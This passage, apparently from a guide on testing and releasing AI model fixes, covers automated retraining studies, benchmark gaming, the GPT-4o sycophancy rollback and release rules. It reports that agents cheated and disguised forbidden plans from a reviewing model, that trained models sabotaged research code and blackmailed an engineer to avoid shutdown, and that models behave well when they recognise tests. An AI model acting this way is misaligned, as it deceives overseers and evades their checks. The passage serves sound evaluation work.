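3. **Write paired queries.** For each hypothesis, A3 produces 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts. With sycophancy, the user in a harmful query rejects a correct answer, and the user in a harmless one corrects a real mistake.
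4. **Set some hypotheses apart.** About 70% of the data goes to training and 20% to validation, both drawn from the same hypotheses. The remaining 10% comes from different hypotheses that A3 never trains on, often the most complicated ones.
5. **Train, measure and adjust.** A3 retrains the model with LoRA, mixing in ordinary training data so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. It reads the results and picks new settings, up to 30 times.

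With the harmless counterparts included, a model can't pass by never changing its answer. Step 4 serves the same purpose as keeping all messages from one spam campaign in the same set.

Zhang and colleagues set two limits in advance. The failure rate had to fall below 5%, and scores on general benchmarks could drop by no more than 1%. Among the settings that met both, A3 looked for the one with the fewest false alarms on harmless queries. The table shows how two of the fixed models did on benchmarks that other researchers had written.

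| Benchmark | Original model | After the sycophancy fix | After the political-neutrality fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

On A3's held-out hypotheses, the model fixed for sycophancy failed 5.3% of the time, just over the limit. On the outside benchmark, it still scored 42%. The two tests measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a team that had seen only the 5.3% would have thought the problem nearly solved.

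The MMLU-Pro scores are also too imprecise to check the 1% limit. The researchers report them with a margin of 2.5 points, about the standard error for 400 questions, so a true loss of three points could easily have appeared as a loss of half a point. To detect a one-point drop at two standard errors, a team would need about 20,000 questions if it treated the two scores as independent. It would need about 4,000 if it compared the models question by question and 10% of the answers changed.

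A published fix can make a model worse in a new setting. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model on an older dataset that others had made to reduce sycophancy, the model became more sycophantic on A3's tests and scored lower on an outside benchmark.

Training settings don't reliably carry over between models either. The researchers also worked on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which is about the same size as Qwen. They first tried a simple comparison method that mixed the training examples at random and used settings chosen by hand for Qwen. Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, little better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. A3 avoided this drop by using ordinary data for 85% of Llama's training. That left little training for the fix, and sycophantic failures fell by only a little over two percentage points. The researchers suggest including safety examples in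 a model's general training from the start, because adding them afterwards can overwrite what it has learned.

### Ten failures and several layers of tests

The most thorough published check of retrained models is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard.

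Because nobody could interpret the resulting weights, the researchers made sure the training method could be inspected. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its data and method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

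**Several benchmarks, combined so that none can be neglected.** Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the fix achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Suppose a fix closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.01 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.60, but the geometric mean is only 0.20. If any benchmark fails to improve at all, the whole score is zero.

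The researchers tested whether this mattered by having one team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the test with three jailbreak benchmarks and one team for each. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three, but the winning methods' average change was close to zero on benchmarks that the teams hadn't optimised.

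The agents never learned that the **hidden benchmark** existed. It had to involve the same cause as the visible benchmarks but use different material. The cause had to match because a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because it was told to, and a fix for one shouldn't have to cure the other. For each of the ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

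The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its score for the chosen method was no longer independent. For an independent check, they kept a separate test using Petri, an auditing tool that uses conversations instead of fixed questions. One model invents a scenario and plays the user over several turns, and a judge then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

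The Petri audit also found that the leaderboard tracked behaviour only loosely. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, significantly worse, even though its benchmark score was positive. A method in the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the audit detected no improvement between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. Chen and colleagues sampled only four methods for each of two faults, and they treat how well the leaderboard tracks behaviour as an open question.

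The researchers also applied each chosen recipe to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had worked on. These larger models also improved on the hidden benchmark, which makes it less likely that the recipes worked only because of a quirk of one small model.

### What the capability check let through

The study also rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. Each retrained model answered 300 questions from MMLU (academic subjects), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following exact instructions, such as a word limit). A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for any score lay entirely below the old model's.

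This rule is lenient because, with 200 questions, each interval extends about six or seven points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the score falls by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported fixes passed, yet the IFEval score fell for every one, and for five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. With the fix for reward hacking, the mathematics score also fell by 10 points. Anthropic's summary of the study says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the study's appendix says the check can rule out a collapse without showing that ability is unchanged.

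All ten scores fell, so the fixes probably did make the models worse at following instructions. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen about once in a thousand times. That figure treats the scores as independent, which they aren't fully, because some of the ten share a starting model.

Comparing individual answers, as in the earlier check for regressions, would have been much more sensitive than checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a retrained model breaks 32 of the 200 answers and repairs 8, so its accuracy falls by 12 points. The two confidence intervals may still overlap, in which case the fix passes. McNemar's test gives (32 − 8)² / 40 = 14.4, and a result at least that large would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 times. Both models had already answered the same questions, so this test would have needed no extra runs.

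When Chen and colleagues moved on to fixing ten faults at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, they added checks for other ways a model could merely appear safe. One detected models whose output had become incoherent, which a judge rates as harmless. Another compared each of the ten behaviours with the original model's, so that a method couldn't pass by improving one behaviour while making another significantly worse. This comparison rejected only 2 of 340 attempts on the smaller model. Refusing harmless requests was a far more common fault, involved in 69 of the 73 rejections on that model.

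In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix the same kinds of fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent optimised the Petri score directly, which makes it a visible-test score. Some of the 65% would probably disappear on a different audit.

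### Thirty-nine attempts at cheating

After the main runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then examined each attempt that looked suspicious in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%).

| What the agent did | Attempts (some belong to two groups) |
|---|---|
| Resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score | 26 |
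| Built training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model | 8 |

Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. Luck also helped the honest methods, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the winners' scores upwards.

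The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor found, and the study doesn't estimate how much it missed. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. Planting known cheats would measure the miss rate, as it does for human reviewers.

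The researchers acknowledge harms they could not rule out. They measured general ability only in mathematics, academic knowledge and instruction-following, so a fix could have damaged translation or coding without anyone noticing. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Faults that are very rare or appear only in newer models may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents nothing to optimise and the reviewers nothing to check.

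The capability tests for the retrained spam filter need to cover what the company uses the model for. If the same model also drafts replies to customers and translates invoices, the reviewer needs a few hundred examples of each task, answered by both the old and new versions. A general benchmark such as MMLU is a poor substitute because it tests neither task.

### Safety training that works only in chat

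A retrained model can pass many tests and still behave badly in a setting unlike any of them. Anthropic found a clear case in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats earned a reward. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for research on detecting such cheats, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

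The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a reviewer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable in those tasks also worked better, and seems to have stopped it from connecting the cheats with bad behaviour in general.

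Anthropic's released models had a milder form of the same gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that nearly all the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so it hadn't learned how to behave when it could act. Adding tool descriptions to these chats helped somewhat, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

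The obvious fix was to train the model on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept the transcripts in which the agent didn't. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these and on several alternative datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

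| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An agent resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An agent resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on this test, but they differed on a separate automated audit that covered many other situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call the test-like training risky. It removes the symptom that the test can detect but leaves most of the underlying problem in place, which also makes the test less useful.

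Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

The researchers think the advice data worked because its answers explain why one course of action is better than another. An ablation partly supports this. When making the data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, almost as high as with no training, even though the conversations still concerned ethical dilemmas, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of other things the rewriting may have improved, such as the actions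 the answers recommended.

In another experiment, training on material even less like the test cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The material was a large set of documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. In smaller versions of the experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The researchers don't claim that it would survive training that rewards cheating.

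Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful account. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which found, mostly in experiments on two older models, that some training methods generalized further than others. Even the better methods may not generalize far enough, and the paper says that its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

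A reviewer can look for a fix of this kind by changing the setting while keeping the moral or practical problem the same. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the name has no bearing on what is right. A reviewer of the spam filter could put the same scam in a forwarded thread, an attachment and a message in French. If the 5,000 training messages were all single emails in English, a high score on more emails like them is little evidence that the filter catches the scam in these other forms.

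### When the model recognises the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models can often distinguish the two, because test scenarios tend to be neater and more dramatic than real work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on some of Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, some of the misbehaviour came back.

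Recognition is a particular problem for retraining, because a fix can lower the measured failure rate by making the model better at spotting tests. Let r be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, and m its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise one. If it always behaves well when it knows it is being tested, the measured rate is

(1 − r) × m.

Suppose m is 10% both before and after a fix, but training on thousands of test-like scenarios raises r from 20% to 80%. The measured rate then falls from 8% to 2%. A team would report removing three quarters of the problem, but users would see no change.

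In its experiments on larger models, the study of automated researchers checked whether the models suspected they were being tested. The judge rated each conversation from 1, if the model showed no sign of suspicion, to 10, if it said unprompted that it was being tested and explained how it knew. A method failed if its model scored significantly worse than the original model. The original models scored 1.000 and 1.002, so they almost never mentioned a test.

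That check can detect only suspicions that a model writes down, and written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A model that never mentions a test may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it without writing that down. Examining internal activity, as with Sonnet 4.5, can help distinguish these cases, but it requires access to the weights and some skill in interpretation.

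Another approach is to make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic released a second version of Petri with more realistic scenarios for this purpose in January 2026. Teams can also build tests from their own records, replacing names and private details, since real work contains irrelevant emails and half-finished tasks that invented scenarios often lack. The scenario should also be new to the model. *Teaching Claude Why* used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it during that training.

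A team without access to a model's internals can still run the old and new versions on each scenario twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence saying that the conversation is a test. If the retrained model misbehaves in 6% of the unchanged scenarios and in none of the labelled ones, its good behaviour depends partly on being told that it is being tested. If the rates are equal, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have identified the unchanged scenarios as tests too.

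## Deciding whether to release the fix, and watching it afterwards

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Most of its checks, which included tests, user trials and expert reviews, had given good results. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained how it had wrongly decided to release the update.

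### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

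| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon found that the model praised almost anything. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

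Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

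The company then said it would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was human judgement and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

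### What later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The updated model, known internally as HH, had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the team's warning was more specific than the company's description of a model that felt "slightly off".

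The investigation also found that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Restoring an earlier version would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was live for less than a week, so these cases are not evidence about HH alone. In June 2026, 42 US states demanded records from OpenAI, including records on sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports.

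### Which check would have caught it

A guardrail measure for sycophancy would probably have been enough. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had set a limit on it. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Testing pairs of similar inputs would also have worked, such as the same weak business plan presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. Comparing the old and new models' answers to ordinary messages might have worked too.

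A larger A/B test would not have helped, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

### Vetoes and evidence to weigh

Some findings, such as a breached guardrail limit or a hard-coded test answer, should stop a release whatever the other checks show. A hard-coded answer makes the score meaningless. The editor can remove it and resubmit the fix, but the reviewer then has to rerun the tests.

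Other results are matters of degree. A small gain on fresh messages may justify a few new errors on newsletters, depending on how much staff care about newsletters.

An expert's unease is harder to weigh. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted, so giving every reviewer a veto would stop many good fixes. But ignoring the unease can be worse, as OpenAI found. A reasonable compromise is to hold the release until somebody has turned the objection into a test. For example, OpenAI's testers could have picked out 20 replies that bothered them, and other people could then have compared the old and new models' replies to similar messages without knowing which model wrote which.

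Spotify uses a written rule for product changes, which Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out. The company releases a change only if all four conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly better than its limit.
3. No metric gets significantly worse.
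4. No test of the experiment's own quality fails. One such test checks that users were split between the versions in the intended proportions.

The second condition in Spotify's rule requires evidence that any harm is smaller than the limit, so a test with too little data fails. This is stricter than requiring "no significant harm", which a small experiment will often find because it has too little data.

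A long list of guardrails can block harmless changes. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten clear it only 11% of the time. To keep the overall chance of approving a good change at 80% or more, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% failure rate among the ten guardrails and the success test. Each test then needs about a 98% chance of passing a good change (1 − 0.20/11), which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance. The significance level for the guardrails can stay the same, because a harmful change has to pass every guardrail, so adding more doesn't make it more likely to be approved.

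### Why many passes can mean little

Suppose that 20% of proposed fixes are bad, and that each check misses 20% of the bad ones but never rejects a good one. A fix that passes one check then has a 4.8% chance of being bad. If the checks' mistakes are unrelated, a fix that passes five checks has less than a 0.01% chance of being bad.

Now suppose that 15% of bad fixes have a fault that none of the five checks can detect, as sycophancy was for OpenAI's evaluations. Each check still misses 20% overall, so its individual record looks the same. But after five passes the chance that the fix is bad is still 3.6%:

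(0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80) ≈ 0.036.

The last four checks have lowered it by barely more than one percentage point. Adding one check of a different kind, which catches 80% of bad fixes, including those with the hidden fault, would lower it to 0.7%. Before adding another test, a reviewer should therefore ask what sort of harm all the existing tests could miss.

### The decision on the spam filter

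Here is the evidence on the edited spam prompt. All the numbers are invented, as before.

| Evidence | Result | How the reviewer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank alerts in the test set | 3 of 6 blocked, against a limit of 2 in 1,000 | Veto |
| Visible messages | 30 more correct | Little weight, because the editor had read them |
| Fresh messages | 2 more correct, with a margin of about 19 either way | No clear gain |
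| Visible messages newly wrong | 40, of which 35 are real messages | Counts against the prompt |
| Real notices that resemble scams | 13 of 20 delivered, down from 19 | Counts against the prompt |

The bank alerts are reason enough to refuse the new prompt, but the reviewer should refuse it even without them. On the fresh messages, the new prompt corrected 46 labels and broke 44. If those changes divide between spam and real mail as they did on the visible messages, then for every thousand messages the new prompt stops about 37 more pieces of spam and blocks about 35 more real messages. The old prompt is then better if losing a real message is even slightly worse than seeing a piece of spam. On the visible messages, the old prompt was better only if losing a real message was more than twice as bad as seeing a piece of spam.

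Whoever refuses to release the fix should tell the editor what to try next. The narrower fix is to restore the old prompt and, with permission from whoever runs the mail program, raise its 500-character limit, which caused many of the misses. The editor can then add a rule about fake parcel fees as a separate edit, with the courier's genuine notice beside it as an example of real mail.

Suppose that raising the limit gives these results:

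| | Repaired | Newly wrong | Correct, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | 20 | 4 | 820 → 836 |
| Fresh messages | 22 | 4 | 815 → 833 |

This is the better fix, even though its visible score is 14 lower than the rejected prompt's, because its gain carries over to fresh mail. If the change made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 2,000 by McNemar's test. The reviewer logs this second use of the fresh set. The reviewer also has to check the 1,500 bank alerts and the response time, since longer messages take longer to process. If both are within their limits, the fix can go to the first stage of release.

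### Running the new version unseen

In a shadow deployment, the new version processes real inputs alongside the old one, but users receive only the old version's results. Zhou recommends this for high-risk uses, followed by a limited release with stopping rules set in advance. Nobody has yet evaluated Zhou's framework across several organisations.

Suppose the company using the spam filter receives 20,000 messages in two weeks. If the two versions disagree as often as they did on the fresh messages, they will disagree on about 520, and people need to label only those. The company pays to run both versions, but no employee loses a message to the new one.

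A chatbot is harder to run unseen, because what a user writes next depends on the answer they have just read. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a partial solution. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the procedure:

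1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to each one.
2. Generate the new model's reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Estimate how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed grading prompt.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content had changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, predicted it correctly in 7. The simulation's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

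For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. In one badly wrong forecast, the researchers predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator but present this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

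OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so a problem affecting one user in 200,000 each week would reach 4,000 people. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. It could probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if a grader had looked for it, but it couldn't have shown what happens when a user and a flattering model encourage each other for weeks.

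Teams without conversations of their own can use WildChat, a public collection. OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when based on 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Exposing a few users first

In the next stage, a small, randomly chosen share of users gets the new version. Volunteers are a poor substitute, because people who ask for new features may tolerate faults that would annoy everyone else.

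Releasing the fix to a small group limits the harm it can do, but also how much the team can learn. If 5% of the company's staff get the new spam filter, they will receive about 25 of the company's 500 monthly bank alerts. A filter that blocks 1% of alerts, five times the limit, would still deliver all 25 about 78% of the time. This stage can reveal crashes, delays and complaints, but the evidence on bank alerts has to come from the separate set of 1,500 and the shadow run.

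### Measures that improve before they get worse

Online experiments typically run from three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that the short-term and long-term effects of a change seldom have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months.

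Changes to the quality of content are one of the main exceptions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a group of users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

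*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a similar case at the search engine Bing. During a test, a bug made the results much worse, and queries per user rose sharply because people had to search again.

Flattery resembles these cases because it changes the quality of an answer in a way people may enjoy at first. But the comparison has limits, since the workshop's evidence came mostly from feeds, search and shopping, and its participants thought published work overstates reversals because they make interesting stories.

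A longer test might not have helped OpenAI either. The platforms' long-term goals are mostly commercial, such as keeping people on the service after six months, and a flattering chatbot might do well on that for a long time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may also use a chatbot more. Even so, the number of people who return each day is a poor measure of whether users are better off.

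Goodhart's law applies to short-term measures too. One workshop participant gave the example of engagement on day 7, which may predict engagement on day 60 until somebody starts sending a notification every seven days.

For the spam filter, the immediate measure is how often staff move messages out of the spam folder. Lost orders take longer to discover, perhaps until a customer phones three weeks later, so somebody should read a random sample of blocked messages every week instead of waiting for complaints.

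OpenAI also looks for problems after release by using models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It found these about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This search is suited to failures that annoy people, but it would tend to miss flattery, which can leave the user happier. A random sample is therefore still needed.

### Conditions for withdrawal

Before anyone sees the live results, the team should decide what would make it withdraw the fix. Here are some invented conditions for the spam filter.

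| Measure | Investigate | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine bank alerts blocked in a month | 2 | 4 |
| Customer orders blocked that the old version would have delivered | 1 | 3 in a week |
| Answers that the mail program can't read | – | 1 |
| Slowest 5% of responses | Slower than the old version for an hour | Slower for a whole day |

The numbers for bank alerts come from the guardrail limit, which is an average of one lost alert a month. A filter exactly at that limit would lose two or more alerts in about 26% of months and four or more in about 2%. Losing two in a month could therefore easily be bad luck, but losing four probably isn't.

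Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests each day's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 51% chance of at least one in two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Sequential tests adjust for repeated checks. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues use these tests to check for harm ten times, but test for success only once, at the end. This lets a team stop a harmful change early without declaring success because of one day's chance result.

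The plan should also name a person who can withdraw the fix without calling a meeting, and a version to go back to. The team should run its newest tests on that version too, because it may have faults of its own. OpenAI went back to GG, which had a milder form of the same fault. Rehearsing the withdrawal shows how long the full process takes, which can be a day, as it was at OpenAI.

### How much checking a change deserves

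Nobody can run every check on every edit. Zhou suggests tiers of testing, where a minor change to a prompt gets a focused subset of tests and a new model provider triggers the full regression and misuse tests. The table adapts that idea. Its times are rough estimates, except for the lengths of user experiments, which come from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Small prompt edit, used within one company | Read the edit; compare old and new case by case on visible and fresh messages; test the guardrails and 20 pairs of similar inputs; keep the old prompt ready | About a day |
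| New model, or new code around it | All of the above, plus a causal test, the full regression set, misuse tests, a shadow run and a limited release | Several weeks |
| Model used by millions | All of the above, plus simulated deployment, tests of personality and behaviour, independent reviewers who can block the launch, and a group of users who keep the old version for months | Three days to three months for a typical user experiment, longer for the group on the old version |

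Labelling accounts for much of the day listed in the first row. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 fresh messages take a little over four hours to label, though the same set can test several fixes if nobody reads its failures. Computing use varies more and can reach 45 million tokens for one test run, as it did in Wahi's system.

The tier should depend on how many people the change affects, how badly it could hurt one of them, how soon anyone would notice and whether the harm can be undone. The number of words or weights that changed is a poor guide. A two-line edit to the prompt of a system that gives medical advice belongs in a higher tier than a complete rewrite of the prompt of one that sorts newsletters. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and concluded afterwards that no launch is small.

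If the live system is already blocking every bank alert, waiting a week for tests does more harm than it prevents. In an emergency like this, the team should first go back to a version it has already checked, as long as that version doesn't share the fault, and then test the repair in the usual way. If there is no such version, the team can release a narrow patch after testing only the guardrails, and run the remaining checks while the patch is live.
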